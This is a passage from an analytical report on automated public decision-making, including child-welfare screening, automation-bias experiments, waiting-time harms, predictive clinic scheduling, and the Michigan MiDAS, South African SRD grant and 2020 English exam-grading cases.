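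Allegheny was still using the tool in October 2026. Its current web page, also called *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The older page said it predicted removal from home, and Rittenhouse and colleagues still described it that way in 2026. The new wording is easier to understand, but it hides the assumption that critics dispute. Oregon has stopped using its tool and California has dropped plans for one, both partly because of concerns about racial equity.

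### Do officials elsewhere correct the machine?

Experiments on how people respond to algorithmic advice have had mixed results. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, published three experiments from the Netherlands in 2023. Participants received advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted the advice. Automation bias would have led them to follow the algorithm more often than the expert.

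They did not in either the first experiment, with 605 participants, or the second, with 904. The second experiment also tested for selective adherence, which means following algorithmic advice mainly when it matches one's existing beliefs or stereotypes. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a negative stereotype about an ethnic minority, but this was equally true of advice from a human expert.

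The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither effect. It took place shortly after the childcare benefit scandal, when Dutch officials had good reason to be alert to discrimination by algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that this is why selective adherence disappeared. If so, the effect could return as memories of the scandal fade.

An experiment published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025 gives less reason for confidence. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some worked with a system that discriminated by gender, and others with one designed to be fair. The two groups were equally likely to follow the recommendations, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and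 wanted guidance on when to override the system.

This result is consistent with the findings from Allegheny, because the errors were of different kinds. A screener can see from one family's records that the family's score is too low. But a recruiter may never notice that women are losing out overall, because each recommendation can look reasonable and the pattern appears only when someone adds up the results.

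People can also overrule a system too often. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment that compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy, who are closer to serving officials but still in training. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The percentages seem to include trials with correct advice, so the share of incorrect advice that people followed was probably higher.

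Rejecting good advice can cancel out the benefit of catching bad advice. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and officials overrule half of its wrong advice and a tenth of its right advice. They correct 5 mistakes and introduce 9, so the total rises from 10 to 14. Review reduces mistakes only if:

share of advice that is wrong × share of wrong advice overruled > share of advice that is right × share of right advice overruled

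In Allegheny, workers overruled 43% of the mistaken high-risk notices, but also about a third of the correct ones. If every correct notice had deserved an investigation, these overrides would have reduced mistakes only if more than four in ten notices were mistaken. But many correct notices did not deserve one, for instance because the call described nothing serious or the county had just visited the family. To judge oversight, researchers therefore need to know not only the override rate but also what happened to the people afterwards, as in Colorado.

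The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. This conclusion fits these results better than any general claim that people do or do not defer to machines.

### Whether oversight rules excuse bad tools

Many laws and policies let governments use algorithms as long as a person makes the final decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that such rules have two flaws. First, people are bad at overseeing algorithms. They defer too much or depart from the advice in the wrong cases, and they may add their own biases. Second, the rules create a false sense of security, which lets an agency adopt a poor tool on the grounds that a person will check it, and then blame that person when something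 goes wrong.

The evidence from Allegheny and Colorado counts against a strong version of the first argument. Workers in Allegheny caught many scores that were too low, and teams in Colorado seem to have made better choices with a score than without one. Green could reply that these agencies are unusual. Allegheny disclosed its fault and gave outside researchers the data, and the Colorado county allowed a randomised trial. Agencies that do neither may supervise their staff less carefully.

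His second argument holds up better. Workers in Allegheny made up for many wrong scores in individual cases, but apparently without realising that the program had a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have discovered it if the screen had shown the information behind the score. The tool kept producing wrong scores until someone found the fault, and more than half of the families with a false high-risk notice faced an investigation.

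Having a screener also does not settle whether the county should predict removals at all. Green would require agencies to show, before they use a tool, that it is suitable and that people can oversee it properly. The evidence from the Colorado trial is close to what he wants, although it came from using the tool on real families.

The two American cases also suggest that review worked mainly because workers had information that the model lacked. In Allegheny, they had information from the call and could look up the records the program had miscounted. In Colorado, the partners deliberately left the current allegation out of the model, so workers knew what they could add. An asylum caseworker who reads only the summary has no such extra information.

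They also had enough time to use that knowledge. The time need not be long, since about three-quarters of the discussions in Colorado took less than 15 minutes, but around five people shared the work there. A caseworker with a daily target would have to look up the same records alone.

Finally, they could disagree without being punished. Teams in Colorado were free to ignore the score. In Allegheny, staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop a high-risk case, and still did so about a third of the time. Staff who never see the score, such as those who check Universal Credit advances, cannot disagree with it.

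These conditions may not last. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the screeners they studied had learned the job before the tool existed and knew how to read the raw records. Ten years after the launch, many of their successors have presumably never worked without a score, and researchers do not know whether these newer screeners would catch the same fault.

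## Scheduling: who waits, and what waiting costs

Slower visa streams and the one-day wait for some Universal Credit advances were side effects of sorting and checking. Scheduling software controls delay directly. It decides when an official acts in a case, not whether. Studies of asylum seekers and disability claimants show that a longer wait can leave people worse off for years, even if they eventually get the right decision.

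### Refugees who waited longer for the same answer

The effect of a wait is hard to separate from the effects of whatever caused it. Someone in poor health may have a complicated claim that takes longer, and may also struggle to find work afterwards. A simple comparison of people with long and short waits would then overstate how much waiting reduces employment.

Hainmueller, Hangartner and Lawrence (2016), in *When lives are put on hold*, got round this by using the Swiss migration office's tendency to let claims from one country pile up and then decide them as a batch. Similar people could therefore wait very different lengths of time by chance. The study compared refugees who had the same origin, entered in the same week and were alike in age, sex, religion and other respects. All of them had applied between 1994 and 2004 and eventually received protection. Each extra year of waiting lowered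 their later employment rate by 4 to 5 percentage points. This loss was large, since according to the Immigration Policy Lab's *Lives on Hold* the average wait was 665 days and only about 21% of these refugees had jobs.

Hainmueller and colleagues think the cause was discouragement. Hvidtfeldt, Schultz-Nielsen and colleagues (2018), in *An estimate of the effect of waiting time*, applied the same method to 14,528 refugees in Denmark and attributed nearly all of the loss in employment to having less time to find work after getting a permit. Suppose two refugees apply on the same day, and one waits a year longer for a residence permit. Ten years later, that refugee has had one year less to find work. In Denmark the employment rate rose by about 3.6 percentage points for each year after the permit, so the lost year lowers expected employment by that amount. The waiting itself had an estimated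 effect of +0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero, which makes the total loss 3.2 points. Hvidtfeldt and colleagues do not rule out other differences between the refugees, and they do not make a strong causal claim.

Sweden's experience also points to lost time. Waits there more than doubled within a few months in 2014 because applications rose, so people who applied slightly later waited much longer. Åslund, Engdahl and Rosenqvist (2022), in *Limbo or Leverage*, found that each extra month of waiting lowered earnings over the first four years by 2.3%. They found no harm to health, and at a given time after the decision, people who had waited longer were doing better at work. Sweden was a favourable place to wait because asylum seekers could generally work and choose where to live, but the authorities recorded only 494 of them as employed in 2015.

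All three studies found that waiting leaves people worse off, but their findings differ on whether the damage lasts. Everyone studied received a favourable decision, so none of the loss would have appeared in a count of wrong decisions.

### Disability claimants with slow examiners

The US Social Security Administration pays disability insurance to people whose health prevents them from working. *Does Delay Cause Decay* (Autor, Maestas and colleagues, 2017) studied people whose claims received a first decision in 2005. Within each state office, claims went to examiners more or less at random, and slow examiners took 1.9 months longer than fast ones. Slow examiners approved about as many claims as fast ones, so getting a slow examiner lengthened a claimant's wait without changing the chance of approval.

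Among people awarded disability benefits at the first decision, each extra month of processing reduced later employment by 0.39 percentage points and annual earnings by $126. Claimants have to stay largely out of work while they wait, and Autor and colleagues think their ability to work declines during that time. The law bars payment for the first five months of a disability, so a quicker award in that period doesn't let anyone try working again sooner. In support of their explanation, extra processing time had no detectable effect within those months, but each extra month after them reduced employment by 0.46 percentage points.

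For all claimants, winners and losers, the effect was 0.31 points a month. The average wait, including appeals, was 13.5 months:

13.5 × 0.31 = 4.2 percentage points

This assumes that the thirteenth month of waiting does as much damage as the first, and comparing examiners whose waits differ by less than two months cannot really test that. Agencies also could not cut the wait to zero. By six years after the first decision, the estimated loss had shrunk to 1.6 points.

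The study also allows a rare comparison between the effect of a decision and the effect of the time it takes. Receiving the benefit reduced employment because some people who could have worked stopped, but the short-run reduction averaged only 2.4 points across all claimants. The delay had a larger effect because everyone had to wait, while only some received the benefit. The two losses differ, since a person who stops work after an award has the benefit to live on. The delays came from human examiners, and would have to be compared with the delays under any software that replaced them.

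*Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that nearly 110,000 claimants died between 2008 and 2019 before receiving a final decision. The delay did not necessarily cause these deaths, but an award made after death could no longer help the claimant.

### How an accurate prediction makes some patients wait longer

Many clinics book two patients into one slot because they lose time when patients miss appointments. Newer systems predict each patient's chance of not attending and double-book the slots most likely to go empty.

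In an invented clinic, the software double-books any half-hour slot with a predicted no-show chance of 25% or more. Patients in group A miss 30% of appointments and those in group B miss 15%, and to keep things simple, everyone matches their group's average. Two group A patients therefore share a slot. The chance that the doctor sits idle in it falls from 30% to 9%, which is why the clinic does it. But a group A patient who attends has a 70% chance of meeting another. If either is equally likely to go in first, the average wait is:

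0.70 × 0.5 × 30 = 10.5 minutes

Group B patients never share a slot, so they never wait for this reason. The cut-off turns a 15-point difference in attendance into a 70-point difference in the risk of a clash. Although the prediction is perfectly accurate, the burden of missed appointments falls on the group A patients who keep theirs.

In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) used data from a large American specialty clinic where Black patients missed more appointments. They found that standard predictive scheduling made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients. Such systems are designed to minimize a weighted sum of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime. That sum does not depend on whether the same people do most of the waiting.

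Samorani and colleagues changed what the software minimises. In place of everyone's waiting time, it minimised that of the racial group expected to wait longest. Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, compare this with the alternatives:

| Method | Racial gap in waiting | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive scheduling | About 30% | None, by definition |
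| No individual predictions | None | 14% |
| Predictions without social and economic data | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | Not significant | 1% |

Removing sensitive data worked poorly because a patient's record of missed appointments still correlates with race. The last method kept the accurate predictions and changed only how the clinic used them. Presumably many schedules are almost equally efficient, and the software can pick one that spreads the waiting more evenly. The clinic would have to use race openly to do this, and Shanklin and colleagues say the law on such corrections is unsettled. A reliable patient with a bad predicted score could still end up in a shared slot.

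These results come from simulations and one clinic's records, and they leave out some of the benefit to patients. In an earlier comparison, cited in *Decision analysis framework for predicting no-shows to appointments using machine learning algorithms*, adding predictions to overbooking cut patients' waiting by at least 6% and staff overtime by 27%. One group of patients could in principle wait less than under crude overbooking and still wait longer than another.

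Researchers are still developing these systems. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes waiting, idle time and overtime as the usual quantities to minimise, which suggests that the racial correction has not become standard.

### Phoning patients instead of double-booking them

A clinic can use the same prediction to help someone attend. Patients in England missed about 8 million of 124.5 million outpatient appointments in a year, at a cost of around £1.2 billion, according to National Health Executive's *AI expansion launched to tackle missed appointments*.

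Mid and South Essex, a hospital trust serving 1.2 million people, tested Deep Medical's software for six months in 2023. The software offers evening or weekend slots to people who cannot easily leave work, and makes what NHS England's *NHS pilots artificial intelligence software to cut missed hospital appointments* (2023) calls "intelligent back-up bookings". Missed appointments fell by 30%. pharmaphorum's *NHS will expand use of waiting list-busting AI after pilot* reports that the pilot prevented 377 missed appointments and let the trust see 1,910 more patients, and that the trust estimated it could save £27.5 million a year. In March 2024 NHS England announced an expansion to ten more trusts, and that July Mid and South Essex extended the software to all its departments.

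The trust could not have seen 1,910 more patients just by filling appointments that people would otherwise have missed. If 377 is 30% of those appointments, there were only about 1,260 to fill. The other patients must have come from refilled cancellations, back-up bookings or extra capacity. If back-up bookings put two people in one slot, the benefit may have come partly from the practice that made Black patients wait longer in the American clinic. The published totals count the patients seen but not how long they spent in the waiting room. The NHS Innovation Accelerator's *Deep Medical* describes the pilot as independently assessed, but a fall in missed appointments over six months could still have had other causes.

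Manchester's hospital trust uses a tool called DNAPredict to score each appointment from 1 to 100 for the risk that it will be missed. Staff then phone high-risk patients to ask what might stop them coming. Carter reports in *How are Shelford trusts working to reduce missed appointments* that the rate of missed appointments among high-risk patients at one surgical hub had fallen from 44% to 14% since August 2025, allowing 2.5 more operations a week.

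These are the trust's own figures, and they don't seem to fit together. Staff phoned only 14% of high-risk patients in 2025. Even if every one of those patients attended, the no-show rate would have fallen only from 44% to about 38%. Either the hub phones a much larger share of its patients, or the reported 14% no-show rate covers only the people staff reached, who were probably more likely to attend anyway. The trust could measure how much the calls help by phoning a random half of the high-risk patients for a month. The tool looks worth using even if the true effect is much smaller, because a mistaken score leads only to an unnecessary phone call.

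### Changing the order of disability appeals

The SSA tried changing the order in which staff at its Appeals Council, the last stage of appeal inside the agency, handled their cases. A program used details such as the claimant's age, impairment and state to group similar cases. Each official kept the same randomly assigned cases but received a suggested order. Someone who reads ten back-injury cases in a row needs to look up the rules on back injuries only once.

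The SSA reported that processing time fell by 12% and that appeal judges returned 7.5% fewer cases to staff for more work. ACUS's *Government by Algorithm* (2020), a report to a federal body that studies administrative procedure, could not establish how the agency had calculated these figures. Officials could choose whether to use the suggested order, so those who did may have been the most motivated. The report also warns that officials working through a batch might overlook a claimant's other conditions, such as depression alongside the back injury. Glaze and colleagues, some of whom built the SSA's tools, write more cautiously that grouping "appeared" to save time, and say it ran for a limited period.

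Grouping can in principle shorten everyone's wait, because staff finish more cases. At the hearing stage, the SSA also used a model to estimate each claimant's chance of winning and moved the likely winners to the front. Judges did not see the estimates. The agency reasoned that disabled people should get their money as soon as possible. That is a good reason, but it makes other claimants wait longer.

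Suppose an office has 100 appeals and decides one a day in random order. If it moves ten likely winners, picked by a model, to the front, those ten people wait an average of 45 days less and the other 90 an average of five days more. The total wait is unchanged. This may be a fair exchange if the model is right. ACUS reports that the SSA's model predicted full success for 10% of cases and that judges granted significantly fewer. Some of the people who were moved forward therefore lost, while others with good claims that the model did not recognise were moved back.

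A separate program, Quick Disability Determination, finds new applications that are likely to succeed and easy to document. Since 2010 an examiner has been able to approve these without a medical expert, but still needs one to refuse. Canada's visa triage similarly can speed up an approval but cannot refuse anyone. The program excluded disabilities that began earlier from faster processing, a criterion that ACUS could not find stated in law or regulations.

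None of this has solved the agency's larger problem, a backlog of disability cases that the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report Executive Summary* (2025) described as unprecedented.

### The second queue

The evidence on scheduling software is much thinner than the evidence on screening and triage, which includes error rates by nationality and age, comparisons with random samples, and Colorado's randomised trial. The best studies of waiting measure delays that software did not cause. Evidence on the scheduling tools themselves comes mainly from simulations, one clinic's records, and figures that hospitals and the SSA produced about their own projects.

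There is even less evidence about the queue that can form when software clears simple cases at once and leaves the rest waiting for a person. *The human-review queue is the next digital divide*, an opinion article by do Nascimento, gives the example of the provincial council of Gipuzkoa, in Spain, which sorts incoming documents by how confident its program is. High-confidence documents go straight to the right department, an officer approves medium-confidence ones with a click, and staff handle the rest by hand. Do Nascimento worries that people with variable incomes or unusual papers will end up in the slow queue, but has no measurements showing that they do.

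Automating simple cases could lengthen the wait for complex ones if an agency also cuts too much staff time. For example, a hypothetical agency gets 1,000 cases a week. Staff need 15 minutes for each of 800 simple cases and 90 minutes for each of 200 complex ones, or 500 hours in total. The agency automates the simple cases and halves its staff time to 250 hours. The complex cases alone need 300 hours, so a backlog forms and grows by about 33 cases a week.

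| | Wait before | Wait a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cases | 20 days | Same day |
| Complex cases | 20 days | 73 days |
| Average | 20 days | 15 days |
| Median | 20 days | Same day |

The agency could truthfully announce that the average wait had fallen by a quarter. It would have to publish other figures for anyone to notice the problem:

- The median and 90th-percentile wait for cases that go to a person, separately from the rest. A 90th percentile for all cases would miss the queue entirely if the software cleared 95% of them at once.
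- The age of cases still open. Statistics on finished cases leave out everyone who is still waiting.
- The number of cases entering and leaving the human queue each week. Here, 200 would enter and 167 would leave, so the fault would show in the first week.
- The share of each group whose cases go to a person, and the share who give up before anyone looks.

Automation need not have this effect. If the agency had cut staff time to 350 hours instead of 250, there would have been more than enough time for complex cases. Do Nascimento notes that New Zealand's police used automated routing and central case management to cut response times on non-emergency reports from as long as two weeks to four hours. But few governments would know which outcome they had. He cites a 2026 OECD report which found that 35 of 36 member countries used AI in government, but only ten reported measuring its effects.

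He also proposes that agencies should normally suspend any penalty, deadline or loss of benefit until a person has reviewed the case. This would protect people who already receive a benefit, at the cost of some overpayments while they wait. It would do little for a new applicant like Dana Holt, who had no payment to keep. She would need an interim payment or a limit on her wait.

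## When the formal decision itself was automated

In Michigan from 2013 to 2015, in South Africa since 2020 and in England in the summer of 2020, software made the formal decision, whereas scheduling software delays a decision that an official still has to make. If automating intermediate steps is more dangerous than automating the final decision, these three systems should have done less harm than systems that sort, check and queue cases, or their harm should have been corrected sooner.

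### Michigan: how an unanswered letter became fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. It ran on fixed rules called logic trees, and Judge David Lawson called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". His opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), describes how a case went through it:

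1. The program compared the wages employers had reported with what the claimant had told the agency, and flagged any discrepancy.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who used paper had 14 days to answer, and people who had chosen online contact had 10.
3. If no answer came in time, the program recorded that the claimant had deliberately misled the agency. If the claimant did answer, certain multiple-choice options led to the same finding, even when the claimant denied any intent.
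4. Usually at night, the program issued the finding and demanded the overpaid benefit plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the program demanded payment with interest and then intercepted tax refunds. The agency took any remaining debt from the person's wages.

Fraud requires intent, which the program could not assess. The questionnaire did not help people defend themselves either, because it did not explain why the agency suspected them, as an earlier opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted.

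Many of the questionnaires concerned old claims. MiDAS reviewed cases dating back to 2007, according to Government Technology. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she no longer had much reason to check. Because she did not reply, the agency found a year later that she had committed fraud. It demanded $7,095 back and added a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo later admitted to periodically deleting the agency's email notifications and not reading the letters posted on her account.

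A consultancy, CSG Government Solutions, had advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties too harsh. It had also recommended that an examiner review each finding the system proposed and that the form warn people what would happen if they did not reply, but the agency left out both protections.

### How many of the findings were wrong

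MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state reviewed some of them and found that 93% had been wrongly flagged. Government Technology reports that the agency acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000 people while the system ran without a human check.

Staff had taken some part in another 28,000 findings. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If that rate held for the rest, the agency could not support about 13,300 of the 28,000.

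Cases involving staff therefore had about half the error rate, but this is not a fair test of human review, since staff and software may have handled different kinds of cases. Staff also applied the same logic trees, which required both examiners and the program to find fraud when a questionnaire went unanswered.

The most common fault in the cases with human involvement was income averaging, as in Robodebt. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a three-month quarter. The US Department of Labor disallowed the method, and the agency reversed such findings unless an employer supplied weekly figures. A reversal therefore shows that the agency could not prove its case, but some of these people may still have been overpaid.

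### What appeals and courts achieved in Michigan

In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested in time through its website, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. It reviewed the information he had sent only after that, and concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits. It cancelled the finding in September 2015 and returned his money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

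By then the agency had switched off automatic fraud findings after 22 months of use. To settle an early lawsuit, it agreed to suspend collection and review the old cases. By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The state also passed a law banning fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

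Compensation took much longer. Bauserman and others sued the agency, and in 2017 a state appeals court dismissed the case because they had sued too late. The Michigan Supreme Court revived it in 2019. In July 2022 it ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state when it violated their constitutional right to a fair procedure. A $20 million settlement followed that October, and a judge gave it final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud* reports that more than 3,000 people share the settlement, so the average payment is below $6,700 before legal fees.

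Cahoo's federal case against two agency supervisors failed. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the appeals court noted that she and the three other remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before the state took any money. It held that no earlier case had clearly established that the forms were inadequate, without deciding whether they were. The right to appeal helped the supervisors' defense but did less for claimants, many of whom learned of the finding after the deadline had passed.

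### South Africa: refusal by database and bank balance

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about US$23) a month to adults of working age with almost no income. The government introduced it in May 2020, during the pandemic. About 8 million people receive it, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026).

The High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) sets out how the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) decides who gets the Social Relief of Distress grant. Since April 2022 people have had to apply online. SASSA looks for their names in government databases covering tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and the population register, and a match can lead to refusal without anyone checking that the record is right. SASSA also asks the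 bank how much money the applicant received that month, and refuses the grant if the total is above R624. When the two checks disagree, SASSA follows the bank check. It repeats the bank check every month, according to allAfrica's *Government ordered to "progressively increase" the grant and income threshold*.

The bank check counts deposits as income, whatever they are for. Suppose a woman earns R300 from washing clothes, and a neighbour without a bank account has R400 paid into the woman's account. She has R300 to live on, but SASSA counts R700 and refuses her. The databases can also be out of date, so a man who lost his job a year ago may still be listed as employed.

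Researchers at SALDRU, a South African university research unit, estimated in 2021 that such outdated records led SASSA to reject 4.5 million of 13 million eligible applicants (35%). They inferred this from the age of the data and how often people change jobs. Nobody has checked a random sample of refusals, which would be a much better test. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that, when the case reached appeal, the two organisations that sued the government put the database error rate at 33% and said that 99% of applicants' own appeals against refusal failed.

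A high failure rate is unsurprising given the appeal rules. People had 90 days to appeal but could not submit evidence they had not included with their application, and the online form had no place for extra documents. The woman in the example could not have sent a statement from her neighbour. In court the government conceded that this procedure was too narrow.

The numbers of applications and approvals suggest where people dropped out. The first three rows come from the judgment and the last from Daily Maverick's *High court declares SRD grant regulations unconstitutional* (2025).

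| Month | Applications | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 15.8 million | 10.9 million | 69% |
| April 2022 | 8.1 million | 5.6 million | 69% |
| March 2023 | 14 million | 8.3 million | 59% |
| October 2024 | 17 million | 8.5 million | 50% |

In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes the fall in successful applications to the new digital process. That is plausible for April 2022, when half as many people applied as before. SASSA approved the same share of applications, so the checks do not seem to have become stricter that month. Some people presumably could not use the online form or had not yet managed to, and others may have thought they no longer qualified, because the rules had also lowered the income limit. Later, applications recovered and the share approved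 fell. Some of the later refusals must have been correct, and some followed from an income limit of R624 that the government had not raised since August 2022.

### The ruling and the appeal

In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala struck down both checks, the online-only rule, and the ban on new evidence. He held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business, or investments, so a gift or a neighbour's deposit does not count. He also found the income limit and the grant amount too low, and ordered the government to produce a plan for raising them.

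The government argued that a grant this large needs safeguards against fraud, and that no other method could establish people's means as reliably as their bank records. Twala agreed that safeguards were needed. But SASSA itself had called the bank check a "blunt instrument", and the government had budgeted for 10.5 million people while estimating that 18.3 million qualified. He concluded that the government was using the checks to keep spending down.

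If he is right, better software would not solve the problem, because the errors saved money. Paying R370 a month to all 18.3 million would cost about R81 billion a year, compared with a 2024–25 budget of R33.6 billion. The Treasury replies that public money is limited and the tax base small. That may justify a smaller grant or a lower income limit, but it does not explain why a person below the limit should lose the grant because of an old database entry.

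Twala gave the government leave to appeal in March 2025 (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that one judge doubted that an online form was suitable for applicants too poor to own a phone, and that the Treasury put the cost of obeying the original order at up to R139 billion a year. The government was still waiting for the judgment on 25 November. It has extended the grant to March 2028 and put off a permanent replacement until the court rules, Damons reports. An appeal normally suspends the order it challenges, so refused applicants had not yet received what the judge ordered in January 2025.

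### England: a grade limited by the school's past

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, England cancelled its summer exams. Teachers estimated the grade each pupil would have achieved in each subject and ranked the pupils from strongest to weakest. Ofqual, the exams regulator, feared that some teachers would be more generous than others. So for most A-levels, the exams that decide university entry, Ofqual used the rankings but replaced the teachers' grades with ones calculated by a statistical model.

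The model started from the grades that the school's pupils had achieved in the subject over the previous three years. It then adjusted for whether this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams. Leaving out a final adjustment to national standards, the calculation for each grade was:

share of pupils = past share + matched share × (expected share this year − expected share in past years)

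The matched share is the proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier exam results Ofqual could find. In an invented school, 10% of pupils used to get an A in history. Going by earlier exam results nationally, 20% of this year's pupils should get one, compared with 15% of their predecessors, and Ofqual can match 80% of this year's pupils:

10% + 0.80 × (20% − 15%) = 14%

If 50 pupils take history, the school gets seven As. The pupil ranked eighth gets a B, even if the teachers thought that 12 pupils deserved an A. The model never used the eighth pupil's written work, so that work could not change the grade. An exceptional pupil at a school with weak past results could therefore lose a top grade. Similarly, if someone at a school usually failed, the pupil ranked last there could be given a failing grade.

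Small classes were an exception because the past results of a few pupils predict little. Where a school had very few entries in a subject, Ofqual used the teachers' grades, and for slightly larger groups it combined them with the model's grades. Private schools have more small classes, so they gained from this. The share of their entries graded A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2.0 points at state comprehensives.

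Pupils received their results on Thursday 13 August. Ofqual had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, mostly by one grade. The teachers had been generous, so this figure is not an error rate. Their estimates would have given an A or above to about 38% of entries, up from about 25% the year before. Many pupils would have done worse in an exam than their teachers hoped, but nobody could tell which ones.

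Pupils protested over the weekend. They could appeal only through their school and on narrow grounds. On Saturday Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams and withdrew them within hours. On Monday 17 August, four days after the results came out, the government and Ofqual dropped the model and gave each pupil the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's. They did the same for the younger pupils who received GCSE results later that week. Some A-level pupils had already lost a university place, and universities could not always restore it that year.

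### Why only England corrected its mistake quickly

| | Michigan | South Africa | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal decision | Fraud finding and penalty | Refusal of a grant | Exam grade |
| When people found out | Separately, some only when the state took money | Separately, month by month | All on one morning |
| Appeal | Within 30 days, often missed | No new evidence | Through the school, on narrow grounds |
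| Time until the authority gave up the method | 22 months | Still defending it after four years | 4 days |

The English case supports the view that visible decisions get corrected quickly. Hundreds of thousands of pupils learned their grades at the same time and could compare them with what their teachers had expected. A worker in Michigan who received a demand from the agency could not easily tell that thousands of others had received one too.

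But South Africa's refusals were widely known. SASSA reported millions of them, newspapers covered them, and campaigners had been in court since 2023. England's reversal was also much easier. Ofqual already had the teachers' grades, so it could replace the model's output at once, and higher grades cost the Treasury little directly. Many of the pupils' parents were also people ministers would not want to anger. Correcting the South African grant would cost billions of rand a year and benefit people with very little political influence. Three cases are too few to separate these explanations, but visibility alone does not seem to be enough to bring about a reversal.

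Appeals did not lead to the correction in any of the three cases. They returned Bauserman's money after ten months and helped hardly anyone in South Africa. In England, a weekend of protests achieved more than the appeal rules could have. This weakens the argument that formal decisions are safer because people can appeal them. An appeal helps only if the person learns of the decision in time, can submit the missing fact, and reaches someone who is allowed to depart from the rule.

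The comparative claim that automated intermediate steps do more harm than automated formal decisions also looks weaker. Michigan made 20,000 false accusations in 22 months, or about 11,000 a year. That is about twice as many people as the model for Universal Credit advances wrongly refers if 30% of its referrals are correct, and a fraud penalty is far worse than a typical delay of one day. The estimated 4.5 million wrongful refusals in South Africa outnumber the people who received a debt under Robodebt, even if the estimate is several times too high. Lasting harm is not limited to intermediate steps either, although Robodebt ran for more than four years and the Dutch risk model for more than six.

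Some of the faults arguably began before the formal decision, as a defender of the claim could argue, with averaged wages in Michigan and outdated records in South Africa. Harm should be attributed to the step that introduced the mistake, so the wage averaging counts against Michigan's screening. But treating silence as proof of intent was a fault in Michigan's fraud finding itself, and SASSA's rule that a month's deposits settle whether someone is poor was also a fault in the formal decision. If every wrong decision counted as an intermediate failure because an earlier step contributed to it, no evidence could count against the claim.

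### Why counting scandals cannot settle the question

It is tempting to list the known failures and count how many involved each step. The trouble is that people usually hear about a system only after it has become a scandal, and some kinds of fault are much more likely to become one. In this invented example, four times as many harmful systems automate an intermediate step as automate a formal decision:

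| | Formal decisions | Intermediate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful systems | 100 | 400 |
| Chance that the public finds out | 30% | 5% |
| Known cases | 30 | 20 |

Harmful formal decisions are probably easier to discover than harmful rankings, because a refusal or a penalty produces a letter that a person can show to a lawyer or journalist, while a low place in a queue usually produces nothing. A count of known cases could therefore make formal decisions look like the bigger problem even if they are not. The bias could also run the other way if reporters prefer stories about secret scores and investigate risk models while ignoring a dull rule that wrongly refuses thousands of people.

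Comparing how long known failures lasted is similarly flawed, because a mistake that an agency corrects within a week seldom leads to an inquiry or a lawsuit, and the record therefore consists mainly of slow corrections. England's four-day failure is famous because it affected a whole year group at once. Researchers would probably never hear of an agency that wrongly refused 200 people on a Monday and paid them all by Friday. Automated formal decisions may be corrected quickly more often than the Michigan and South Africa cases suggest.

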